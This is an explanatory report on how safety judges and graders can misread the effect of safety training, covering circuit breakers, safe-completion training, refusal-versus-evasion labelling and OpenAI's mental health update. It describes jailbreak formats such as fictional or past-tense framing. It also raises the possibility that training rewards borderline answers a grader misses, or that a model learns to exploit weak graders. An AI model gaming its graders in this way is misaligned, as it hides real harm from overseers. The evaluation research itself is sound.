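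The team could have tested this explanation with a second judge, but scored SafeLoRA only with Llama Guard. A single-letter answer doesn't help with most requests, so a judge that correctly measured compliance would not flag it, and the gap on ARC might mostly disappear.

The team compared the two judges on checkpoints tuned on Alpaca with ordinary LoRA, which are less likely to give incoherent answers. For Llama 1B, the share of answers that Llama Guard flagged fell between the first and fifth epochs, while the SORRY-Bench evaluator's compliance rate rose overall. A developer could conclude that further training made the model safer or less safe, depending on the judge. The judges disagree partly because an answer can comply with a request and still be harmless. But their scores also agreed less for smaller models, and the team suspects this is because those models' answers are less coherent.

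### Variation between training runs

Besides judge error, the random seed, which fixes the arbitrary choices made during training, can change a safety score even when the training method stays the same. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this in an earlier study from the same institution, *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on general instruction data, repeated each training run with five seeds, and scored 150 checkpoints with SORRY-Bench and its evaluator. In the most extreme case, Llama 1B after four epochs had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

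The score also varied across five tests of the same checkpoint at a temperature of 0.7, where the model picks its words partly at random. This spread was generally wider for tuned models than for the originals, so the "after" measurement may be noisier than the "before". Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average score of the Llama models and had no discernible effect on the Mistral models.

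All of this difference could be real rather than judge error, because two seeds produce two different models and one may be more harmful. But a developer who trains once and sees a 9-point improvement can't rule out a lucky seed. Averaging over several seeds would address that problem, but it wouldn't remove an error that the judge makes every time.

The evaluator also had trouble with answers that were only partly coherent. One prompt asked for insults to use on a mother-in-law who had voted for Biden. A tuned Llama model replied with a vague prediction that something about the economy would be a disaster. The evaluator counted this as fulfilling the request, but Google's toxicity scorer gave it 0.04 out of 1. Fraser and colleagues call the reply essentially harmless.

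### Circuit breakers

Some safety training deliberately makes answers incoherent. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence meant to work even after a jailbreak has got past a model's refusals. Refusal training teaches a model what to write in response to a harmful request, whereas circuit breakers change the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) so that it cannot easily continue once it starts on harmful content.

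The method uses a set of harmful texts and a set of ordinary ones. At each step, the frozen original model and the model in training process the same text, and the training compares their activations, a and b. For harmful text the loss is

max(0, cos(a, b))

where cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The loss reaches zero when the new activations are at right angles to the old ones. For ordinary text the loss is the distance between a and b, so the model learns to leave these activations alone. The harmful texts carry nearly all the weight at first, and the two sets count equally by the end.

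This training does not specify what the model should write instead. Zou and colleagues say it redirects harmful processes towards "incoherent or refusal representations". Llama 3 already refused well, so they added refusals to the ordinary set to preserve that behaviour. The resulting model can still refuse in clear prose, but its text may become incoherent if an attack gets past the refusal.

Across ten test conditions, nine of them attacks, the average share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B. The team checked the HarmBench classifier's verdicts by hand, so false positives on garbled text probably do not distort these figures much. A developer who uses the method without the manual check is not protected against such false positives.

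*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found in a human audit that judges were close to chance on jailbreak answers. It warns that the output of circuit breakers may make judges even less accurate, but it did not test this.

In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) tested four classifiers as judges on 200 harmful answers, 200 refusals or other harmless answers, and 100 garbled outputs from jailbreak attempts. They then ran the same classifiers inside a pipeline that first screens out garbled text.

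| Judge | Garbled answers flagged | Harmless coherent answers flagged | The same, with the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 71% | 2.5% | 13.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 2.5% | 13.5% |
| HarmBench classifier, 7B | 13% | 11.0% | 17.5% |
| HarmBench classifier, 13B | 13% | 28.0% | 28.0% |

WildGuard almost never flagged a coherent harmless answer, so a validation sample without garbled text would have made its specificity look excellent. WildGuard received the harmful request along with the answer, while Llama Guard received only the answer. A judge that can't interpret the answer may base its verdict on the request, which might also explain why Llama Guard did worse in the Canadian study, where it received both.

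Suppose a model gives 200 harmful answers and 800 refusals to 1,000 prompts, and circuit breakers turn all 200 harmful answers into nonsense. WildGuard caught 68.5% of the harmful answers in this test, so before training it would flag 137 of the 200, plus 20 refusals. After training it would flag 142 of the garbled answers and the same 20 refusals. Its flag rate would rise from 15.7% to 16.2%, although the training had removed all the harm. Llama Guard caught 55.5% of the harmful answers, and its flag rate would fall from 13.1% to 5.0%, which still understates the improvement. Garbled text from circuit breakers may differ from the text in this test, so these numbers only illustrate how large the error could be.

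### Screening out garbled answers

The obvious remedy is to filter out garbled answers before they reach the judge. Wertheizer and colleagues' pipeline looks for repeated sentences and phrases, runs a small classifier trained to recognise gibberish, and checks for other signs, such as a lack of common words like "the" and "of". It counts any answer that fails this screen as a failed attack. With the screen in place, none of the four judges flagged any of the 100 garbled answers.

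That result was nearly guaranteed, because the team had used the same gibberish detector to choose the 100 answers. A fair test would need garbled answers chosen by people. False positives on coherent answers also rose, from 2.5% to 13% for WildGuard, probably because a later part of the pipeline labels some coherent answers harmful when they match a list of phrases. A developer could use the gibberish screen without that part.

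Screening addresses the problem of a judge that flags nonsense. It takes little effort, and a developer can apply it to both checkpoints without expert labels. But it introduces its own errors, which can also differ between checkpoints.

The most serious problem is missed harm. A model with circuit breakers may write several usable steps before its text becomes incoherent. Zou and colleagues mention a prompt for which the breakers took effect only after the model had started writing. The pipeline rejects any answer in which a sentence of ten or more characters appears three times, so a working recipe followed by a loop would count as harmless. Since such answers would be more common after training, this rule would lower the pipeline's sensitivity at the checkpoint where the developer hopes to see less harm.

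Very short answers cause a different problem. The pipeline treats an answer as gibberish if one token makes up more than a quarter of it, which is true of almost any answer of three words or fewer. That would catch the one-letter answers from the Canadian study, but also a plain "No," and one-word answers can be meaningful. For example, "False" would be an offensive reply to the Canadian prompt about whether women are really smart enough for high-level jobs.

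Perplexity has the opposite weakness. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting it next to safety scores, and a sudden jump is a useful warning. It is less reliable for filtering single answers, because endless repetition is easy for a language model to predict. A loop can therefore have a low perplexity, while a correct list of chemical names can have a high one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also suggest rewriting the safety prompts in the format of the training task, for example as multiple-choice questions. This would suit a model that will only ever answer such questions.

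The developer must also decide how to count the answers that the screen removes. Suppose a model gives 200 harmful answers to 1,000 prompts before training, and afterwards gives 100 harmful answers, 500 garbled ones and 400 refusals. If the garbled answers count as harmless, the harm rate falls from 20% to 10%. If the developer drops them, the rate after training is 100 out of 500, or 20%, and the training appears not to have changed it. Dropping them also breaks the pairing between checkpoints, which are no longer scored on the same prompts.

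Counting garbled answers as harmless is better, since the harm really has gone, but it hides the fact that the model now fails on half the prompts. Wertheizer and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained circuit breakers into Llama 3 themselves and tested it on 1,320 harmless prompts that look harmful. The share of refusals fell from 66.0% to 17.4%, which on its own looks like a large gain in helpfulness. But 77.1% of the answers were garbled, compared with none before. Common tests of chat quality and knowledge barely registered the damage. (The figure for Mistral was 22.1%. The team was promoting a rival defence and used its own training data, so the original circuit-breaker models may well do better.)

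Reports should count garbled answers as a separate category, for both checkpoints and for both harmful and harmless prompts. A judge prompt in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) has one label for gibberish and another for gibberish that contains harmful elements. The second label is important for circuit breakers because it keeps a partly usable recipe from counting as a success for the defense. People should still read a sample of the answers under both labels, since the judge may miss harmful content in garbled text.

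## Training that replaces refusals with partial answers

Circuit breakers can turn a harmful answer into unusable text. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, aims for answers that are useful but omit the dangerous details. A judge must decide whether an answer leaves out enough detail, which is harder than deciding whether the model refused.

### Three response modes and a product reward

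Refusal training teaches a model to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows the weakness of this approach with two requests to OpenAI's o3, whose safety training used this method. Both requests were for the current, battery, wire length and resistance needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 gave a full calculation when the request was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused when it was worded more bluntly. GPT-5 answered the engineering-style request without any of the numbers, pointing instead to fireworks standards and offering to draft a checklist of questions for suppliers.

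Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model is trained on example answers written by a reasoning model that was given the relevant policy. These examples use three response modes. The model answers harmless requests directly. If the content is restricted but not forbidden, it gives general guidance without operational detail. If it cannot safely fulfil any part of the request, it declines, briefly says why and suggests alternatives.

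The second stage is reinforcement learning. Two reward models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for compliance with the policy and one for helpfulness, and the training multiplies the scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by offering useful alternatives and explaining the refusal well. The scores below are invented to show how the product works for the fireworks request.

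| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with standards and a checklist | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| General explanation with one borderline detail | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Full calculation | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The flat refusal now gets almost no reward, so training encourages the model to say more. But the borderline answer scores slightly higher than the fully safe one. Unless the penalty for small violations is steep, this reward pushes answers towards the limit of what the policy allows, where a judge is most likely to be wrong. An answer scores highest if the safety reward model misses its dangerous detail, because it keeps a safety score of 1 while the detail makes it more helpful. If the judge used for testing misses the same details, training will lower that judge's sensitivity.

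### The two comparisons

Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training in two pairs of models. The controlled pair used a setup similar to o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, and differed by design only in the safety training. The other pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5. These two models also differ in architecture, training data and general ability, which makes the comparison more realistic but makes its results harder to attribute to the safety training.

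All four models answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, four times each. An automated grader, given the policy for the prompt's category, labelled each answer safe or unsafe, with no label for borderline cases. Another grader rated the helpfulness of the safe answers from 1 to 4. A classifier sorted the prompts by intent into benign, malicious and dual-use, meaning the request seems legitimate but could serve a harmful purpose. It tended to err towards "malicious", but because it used only the prompt, its mistakes were the same for both models in a pair.

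| Intent | Controlled pair, safety | Controlled pair, helpfulness | o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Similar | Small gain | Improved |
| Dual-use | Improved | Small gain | Up 9 points |
| Malicious | Similar | Up more than 1 point | Up 10 points |

The controlled pair is better evidence of the training's effect, and it shows a safety gain mostly limited to dual-use prompts. On malicious prompts about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion model did slightly worse. The large gain on malicious prompts appears only between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways.

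The helpfulness scores cover only answers that the safety grader passed. A harmful answer that the grader wrongly passed is probably very helpful to the user, so these errors would raise the helpfulness score as well as the safety score.

Yuan and colleagues also had a model rate the severity of the unsafe answers, this time without giving it the policy. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers had moderate or high severity, compared with 42.7% of o3's. OpenAI explains in a companion post, *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, that the training encourages models to be more careful even when they comply.

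Milder failures are good news, but they make the safety scores harder to interpret. Mild harm is easier to miss, so the grader's sensitivity may have fallen, which would exaggerate the gain. But an "unsafe" answer of negligible severity may be a false positive, and if the new model's cautious answers produced more false positives, the measured gain is too small. The severity ratings alone aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

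### What the human reviewers add

Yuan and colleagues had people compare the models on 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. For each prompt, three to five reviewers saw the two models' answers side by side, in random order and without the models' names. They rated the safety of each answer from 0 to 3 and chose the more helpful one. In the table, ratings of 2 and 3 count as safe.

| | Controlled, refusal | Controlled, safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
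|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Average safety rating | 2.51 | 2.57 | 2.46 | 2.59 |
| Judged more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

Answers with the lowest rating became 33% less common in the controlled pair and 50% less common from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking. This supports the training, because people who never used the automated grader also saw the improvement, so a quirk of that grader is unlikely to explain it.

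The paper does not report whether people and the grader agreed equally well on both models. It reports only that human judgments were consistent with the automated results, and a grader can match the overall pattern of human judgments even if its accuracy changes between models. Suppose the human reviewers are right that unsafe answers fell from 15% to 10%, and the grader has a false positive rate of 5% on both models. If its sensitivity is 0.90 on both, it flags 17.8% of answers before training and 13.5% after. If its sensitivity drops to 0.60 on the new model, it flags only 10.5% after. Both results are consistent with the human judgments, but the second overstates the reduction in unsafe answers by almost half.

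Yuan and colleagues could have compared the grader's accuracy on the two models by running it on the answers that reviewers had already rated and counting disagreements separately for each model. With roughly 300 unsafe answers from o3 and 200 from GPT-5 Thinking, they would probably have detected a 10-point difference in sensitivity if there was one. However, the reviewers had not seen OpenAI's policy, so some disagreements would have reflected different ideas of harm. A second group of reviewers would have had to apply the policy itself to identify the grader's errors.

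The reviewers had a strong record on knowledge work, but the paper doesn't describe them as specialists, unlike the clinicians in OpenAI's mental health update. Some may not have known which detail of a firing circuit matters. The paper also doesn't break down the results by intent, so we can't tell whether the reviewers saw the small decline on malicious prompts that the grader found.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares GPT-5's faster, non-reasoning version with GPT-4o using "not_unsafe", the share of answers that an AI grader does not find in violation of policy. The score rose significantly for illicit requests, which OpenAI credits to safe-completions, and fell significantly for threatening hate and exploitative sexual content. OpenAI's researchers read outputs behind the decline for sexual content and found violations of low severity. The card mentions no such reading for the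 improvements, which are just as likely to be artifacts of the grading.

OpenAI still used this metric in its later system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, on prompts built around cases that existing models had handled poorly. This selection favours the new model. If a judge's labels helped identify the poor answers, some of those answers were false positives, and new answers to the same prompts would score better even without training.

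### A new policy on illicit behaviour

OpenAI also changed its definition of harm. Its earlier policy on illicit behaviour was based mainly on the prompt, and the model was supposed to refuse if a user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy is based on whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The model may now give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, but not troubleshooting help for a thief. If the user states a harmful intention, the model should refuse to give even the overview.

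This policy change affects about two thirds of the test prompts, and it can raise or lower the measured harm rate even if the judge makes no errors. A perfect judge would count GPT-5's car-theft overview as a violation under the old policy but not under the new one. It would flag o3's firing-circuit calculation under the new policy, although the old policy may have allowed it because the request looked innocent. Part of GPT-5's improvement over o3 may therefore come from testing o3 on rules it had not been trained to follow.

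The controlled pair avoids this problem only if both models learned the same policy, and the paper doesn't specify whether they did. Yuan and colleagues could have separated the effects by scoring every answer under both policies. Any difference between an answer's two scores would then come from the definition of harm, provided the grader applied both policies correctly. The human ratings offer some reassurance because reviewers who knew neither policy also preferred the new models, although these reviewers relied on their own ideas of harm, which amount to a third definition.

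The grader may also make different errors under the new policy. Recognising that an answer contains instructions is fairly easy, but deciding whether they would materially help a criminal requires knowledge of the crime and what the criminal could find elsewhere.

### Why partial answers mislead judges

Many early jailbreak studies looked for refusals by substring matching. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) calls this a weak proxy, because an answer that doesn't refuse may still contain nothing harmful. The method is still in use. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) searches about 215,000 answers for 30 refusal phrases as its main metric, though it also reports results from an AI judge.

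GPT-5's answer about fireworks begins with an apology and "I can't help", so a search for refusal phrases would probably classify it as safe, and would still do so if the next paragraph gave the dangerous numbers. If the apology were removed, the search would count the same safe advice as a successful jailbreak.

An AI judge can make either kind of error too. Suppose safety training has the following effect on a model's answers to 1,000 dangerous prompts, and two judges score the answers. The first judge flags everything except refusals. The second flags every full answer but misses four out of five partial answers that give away too much.

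| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 800 | 400 |
| Safe partial answers | 0 | 500 |
| Partial answers that give away too much | 0 | 100 |
| Full harmful answers | 200 | 0 |
| True harm rate | 20% | 10% |
| Flag rate, refusal-seeking judge | 20% | 60% |
| Flag rate, lenient judge | 20% | 2% |

Both judges classify every response correctly before training, so a validation sample from the old checkpoint would show no errors. After training, the first judge has a false positive rate of 56%, and harm appears to have tripled by its labels. The second has a sensitivity of 0.20, and harm appears to have almost disappeared by its labels.

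*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scores answers by whether they legitimise or enable harm, which suits partial answers better than looking for a refusal. But it reports that AI judges tended to classify safe answers as unsafe.

### Judges that mistake compliance for evasion

Giving the judge a separate label for partial answers can hide harm. In *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), eight models labeled the same answers as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. An evasion did not refuse but deflected into fiction, a general overview, disclaimers or vagueness, without usable harmful detail. The answers came from Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 12B, which each received 100 harmful requests in nine jailbreak formats.

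The table shows the share of answers that each of six judges, out of all those tested, labelled compliant. It also shows how many of the answers labelled compliant by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reference judge, were given the same label by the other judges. The last row gives estimates from people who labelled a sample.

| Judge | Qwen, compliant | Gemma, compliant | Qwen, kept of 152 | Gemma, kept of 128 |
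|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% | 14 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% | 53 | 42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% | 92 | 60 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% | 152 | 128 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% | 151 | 119 |
| People | 27.1% | 28.2% | – | – |

Llama 3.1 8B did not label any of Gemma's 900 answers compliant, yet it agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of them. Most of the answers were refusals, so a judge that always answered "refusal" would have agreed on 71.6%. The three smallest judges in the table labeled most of the compliant answers "evasion". Size doesn't fully explain this, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than a version of the same model with over five times as many parameters.

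Bin Safi suggests that the small judges responded to surface features. Some jailbreaks ask for harmful information as a story or a historical account, and the judges' instructions describe evasion in the same way. Qwen gave 26 compliant answers framed as fiction. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B recognised none of them as compliant, while gpt-oss-20b recognised all of them. Bin Safi did not test the explanation by changing the judges' instructions.

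Even a much larger judge, Llama 3.3 70B, treated the two models' answers differently. By its labels, Gemma complied 39% less than Qwen. The difference was 16% by the reference judge's labels, while human labels showed Gemma complying slightly more, though with a wide margin of error. On a jailbreak that turns requests into questions about how people did something in the past, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the reference judge on 40 of the 45 Qwen answers that the reference judge had labeled compliant (89%), but on only 33 of 63 for Gemma (52%). The instructions and jailbreak format were the same, so the difference must come from the answers. This comparison treats the reference judge as correct, but it was often wrong. A person checked 39 Qwen answers that it had labeled evasive and found that 13 gave the user what they had asked for.

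Safe-completion training makes models write more general overviews and warnings, which these judges associate with evasion. When such an answer reveals too much, they would probably miss it. Bin Safi did not test this directly. The error may be much smaller with purpose-built safety classifiers, yes-or-no instructions or judges told to reason first, none of which Bin Safi tested.

A separate problem is how to define the boundary between refusal and evasion. A model asked how to steal card data may instead explain how to protect it, much like the redirections that OpenAI rewards. When Bin Safi decided to count such answers as evasion rather than refusal, the share of Qwen's answers that Claude Opus 5 classified as non-refusals rose by 8.9 points. Further revisions brought the total rise to 16.3 points, while the compliance rate hardly changed (21.8% and 22.0%). A developer who tracks refusals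 could therefore see a large change after training that is unrelated to harm.

Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each judge uses each label. This takes no extra work and would have shown immediately that Llama wasn't using the compliance label. For a before-and-after comparison, the developer should do this for both checkpoints and with several judges. With only one judge, a shift from "compliance" to "evasion" could mean that training worked or that the judge stopped recognising harm. The formal version of the check also requires at least one judge to label 10% of responses as compliance. In one of Bin Safi's other tests, the highest rate was 8.6%, so the check could not be used. Successful safety training will often push the rate below that threshold.

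### A safety method that raised Llama Guard's flag rate

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, faced this problem with a method that involves no training. Text diffusion models begin with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. At early steps, the denoiser compares the unfinished text with a collection of harmful examples and adjusts the model's word probabilities. If p is the probability the model gives a word and u is its probability according to the examples, the new probability is proportional to

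p × (p/u)^β

where β sets the strength of the adjustment. Words that are more typical of the harmful examples than of the model's own prediction become less likely.

The method often replaced refusals with answers that engaged with the subject. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the refusal rate of a model called LLaDA-1.5 fell from 83% to 6%. With another defence also active, Llama Guard's flag rate rose from 1.0% to 5.0%, while the success rate according to the HarmBench classifier fell from 5.0% to 3.4%. (Each figure comes from the settings that scored best on that metric, so the two classifiers may not have judged the same answers.)

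Yusuf and colleagues give three explanations for such increases:

1. Llama Guard may flag answers that discuss a dangerous subject, even when the content is harmless.
2. Adding a prompt that reminds the model to behave safely may change the style further and strengthen this effect.
3. One benchmark has only about 100 prompts, so a rise of 1 to 3 points there means 1 to 3 more flagged answers and may be chance.

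They report refusals and both classifiers' results to help separate real failures from false positives. They acknowledge that, without human labels, they cannot rule out a real increase in harm.

That caution is justified, because the evidence for the first explanation is fairly weak. The cited evidence is Eiras and colleagues' rewriting study, in which the style change affected the HarmBench classifier much more clearly than Llama Guard. The HarmBench classifier's lower success rate here could therefore be the artifact, and Llama Guard's increase could be real. The two classifiers also measure different things, since an answer can violate one of Llama Guard's categories without fulfilling the request.

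In some tests, the harm rate rose under both classifiers. On the StrongREJECT benchmark, with a filter for unnatural text, LLaDA-1.5's rate rose from 0.3% to 3.5% under Llama Guard and from 0.3% to 2.2% under the HarmBench classifier. These increases come from only a handful of answers, but a fault specific to Llama Guard would not explain why both rates rose.

Yusuf and colleagues also describe a harmful partial answer that Llama Guard labelled safe. The prompt asked for a public campaign against hiring people with disabilities. Another model, Dream, used with the denoiser, wrote about challenging stereotypes and the benefits of diversity, but kept the goal of increasing the "inclusion of able-bodied candidates in the workplace". Yusuf and colleagues expect that human annotators would disagree with Llama Guard's label.

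## OpenAI's mental health update, scored by automated graders and by clinicians

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3, 2025, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives results from both automated graders and clinicians, whereas Yusuf and colleagues had two classifiers but no human labels. On conversations with signs of psychosis or mania, the graders' scores imply that unwanted answers fell by 89%, while the clinicians found 39% fewer. The graders may not be the reason for this difference, because the two comparisons also differed in other ways.

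### Taxonomies for teaching and testing

The update covered three areas: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; self-harm and suicide; and emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. For these areas OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the features of sensitive conversations and what ideal and undesired answers look like. In one published example, a user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model takes the fear seriously but tells the user that no aircraft can do this, then suggests calming exercises and people to talk to.

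OpenAI used the taxonomies to teach the model and to track its performance before and after deployment. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider project by writing ideal answers, rating answers from different models, analysing answers or giving general advice.

Using the same rules to train and grade a model can make the graders less accurate, even though a developer naturally wants to know whether the model follows the rules it has learned. Suppose a taxonomy asks for a crisis line and the grader gives this too much weight. Training could then teach the model to add a crisis line to every answer, including answers that also encourage a delusion, and the grader would miss more of the bad answers. Even a perfect grader would only measure compliance with the taxonomy, and a clinician may object to something the taxonomy leaves out.

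### Three measurements of the same update

In the table, the third row follows from the first two. For psychosis and mania, for example, non-compliance fell from 73% to 8%.

| | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders, August version compliant | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Graders, October version compliant | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Graders, fall in non-compliance | 89% | 61% | 94% |
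| Clinicians, fall in undesired answers | 39% (n=677) | 52% (n=630) | 42% (n=507) |
| Production traffic, estimated fall in non-compliance | 65% | 65% | About 80% |

The graders scored answers to more than 1,000 conversations in each area. OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to draw out bad answers, so the August version's 27% is weak evidence of how it handled ordinary users.

The clinicians' three sample sizes add up to 1,814, and OpenAI reports that psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers, so each n probably counts the answers from all the models combined. OpenAI gives only the relative reductions, without confidence intervals or rates of undesired answers. If the 677 answers were split evenly between two models, and half of the older model's were undesired, a 95% interval around the 39% reduction would run from roughly 26% to 50%. Sampling error alone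 is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

The production estimates depend on finding the relevant conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or about 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and acknowledges that its detection system has to tolerate some false positives. A detector that caught 80 of those 100 messages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would flag about 1,080 messages, 93% of them irrelevant. A change in the detector's accuracy could then alter the measured rate as easily as a change in the grader's accuracy. OpenAI attributes the 65% fall for self-harm to additional safeguards as well as the new model, so this figure does not isolate the effect of training.

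### Other explanations for the gap

The automated graders compared the October version of GPT-5 with the August 15 version, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians found the smaller improvement, although they should have found the larger one if GPT-4o gave worse answers than the August version.

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) offers some evidence that GPT-4o was worse. It reports that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal answers than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If GPT-4o gave 100 undesired answers, the August version of GPT-5 would have given fewer than 75 and the October version 61, so the October version improved on the August one by less than 19%. Correcting for the baseline makes the gap much wider. But the calculation assumes that both comparisons with GPT-4o used the same prompts and the same definition of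 a bad answer, and OpenAI reports neither.

The choice of prompts could explain a lot. OpenAI built the automated tests around cases that its existing models had handled poorly. If most of these cases were failures of the August version, that version would score badly on them, while GPT-4o might do fairly well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) adds that these tests are typically very long conversations whose earlier turns contain bad answers from past models. The clinicians also saw challenging conversations, but OpenAI does not say they were the same ones.

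The results for self-harm fit this explanation. OpenAI had tested for self-harm for years, and the grader and clinician results there are fairly close, at 61% and 52%. The large gaps are in the two areas with new tests. However, the same pattern would appear if the model had learned to exploit weaknesses in new, less refined graders.

The clinicians may also have applied a stricter standard, which could make their results differ from the automated graders' even if both graded correctly. Suppose 100 answers from the old model include 30 dangerous, 30 inadequate and 40 good ones, while 100 from the new model include 3 dangerous, 33 inadequate and 64 good ones. A grader that counts only dangerous answers finds a 90% reduction. A clinician who also counts inadequate answers finds a 40% reduction, from 60 to 36.

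OpenAI describes the graders' standard in two different ways. The blog post presents the 92% as compliance with desired behaviour. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, reports almost the same score for mental health, 0.926, but describes it as "not_unsafe", the share of answers without disallowed content. An answer can easily contain nothing disallowed and still fall short of what a clinician would want.

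Grader error could explain the whole gap only if it were very large. Suppose the graders were right about the August version, and the 39% reduction that clinicians found also applied to the change from August to October. Non-compliance would then have fallen from 73% to about 45%. The graders flagged only 8% of the October answers, so they would have caught at most 18% of the non-compliant ones. For emotional reliance, the same calculation gives about 10%.

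Such a collapse seems unlikely, although some small judges do miss that much. A more moderate loss is harder to rule out. If the true October rate for psychosis and mania was 16%, graders with no false positives would have missed half of the bad answers, and the real reduction would have been 78% rather than 89%. The published numbers are equally consistent with this scenario and with no judge error.

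### The missing comparison

To settle the question, clinicians would label the August and October answers to the same prompts the graders used, applying the graders' definition of a bad answer and not knowing which version wrote each one. OpenAI could then calculate the graders' sensitivity and false positive rate for each version, and work out how much of the measured drop came from changes in either rate.

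This kind of paired expert labelling would not have required a much larger study. The clinicians reviewed about 1,800 answers, enough for 300 from each version in each of the three areas. The graders passed 92% of the October answers on psychosis and mania, so a random sample of 300 would include about 276 that passed. If one in ten of those were bad, the clinicians would find about 28 bad answers, enough to reveal a serious problem.

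Outside researchers have carried out parts of this design. In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026), Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 prompts with signs of psychosis and 79 neutral ones in late August 2025. Clinicians rated the 474 answers without knowing which version had produced each one. The odds of a less appropriate rating were about 14 times as high for psychotic prompts as for neutral ones with GPT-4o, and about 9 times as high with GPT-5 Auto, the default for paying users. This also suggests that GPT-4o was the weaker baseline, but the two confidence intervals overlap widely.

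The free version did worst, with a 43-fold increase, so "GPT-5" and "ChatGPT" are too imprecise to identify a baseline. The study was done before the October update and did not test an automated grader. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had released at least two newer versions by the time the study appeared in a journal.

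*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) did compare an AI judge with clinicians, separately for each chatbot. The researchers, who work at the mental health company Spring Health, simulated 90 conversations in which a user talked to GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3. Most of the users were at some risk of suicide. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five aspects of safety without knowing which chatbot had taken part. The AI judge rated the conversations using the same form.

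The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. With GPT-4o as the judge, its alpha with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81 overall, but 0.92 for its own conversations and 0.71 for Gemini 3's. The other judges showed a similar pattern, so the gap probably isn't due to GPT-4o being biased towards its own conversations.

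These numbers are rough, with only 30 conversations per chatbot, but they support rechecking a grader on each new version. An overall score of 0.81 would have hidden the weaker result for Gemini 3. The judges were also less reliable on the most important cases. The four that Bentley and colleagues tried detected between 77% and 85% of behaviour with a high potential for harm.

### What 71–77% agreement means

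OpenAI reports that its clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time about whether an answer was desirable, and calls this fair. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by rescaling agreement so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both clinicians call half of the answers undesired, they will agree on 50% by chance, and an observed agreement of 74% gives a kappa of 0.48. If they call only a fifth undesired, chance agreement is 68%, and the same 74% gives a kappa of 0.19. A successful update makes undesired answers rarer, so the same observed agreement can correspond to a much lower kappa after the update.

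Two raters can agree often and still have a low kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's medical test HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, with a kappa of 0.51. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge of counselling conversations agreed with experts more often, 78–87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.33–0.39. Harmful answers were probably so common in that sample that the judge and the experts would often have agreed by chance.

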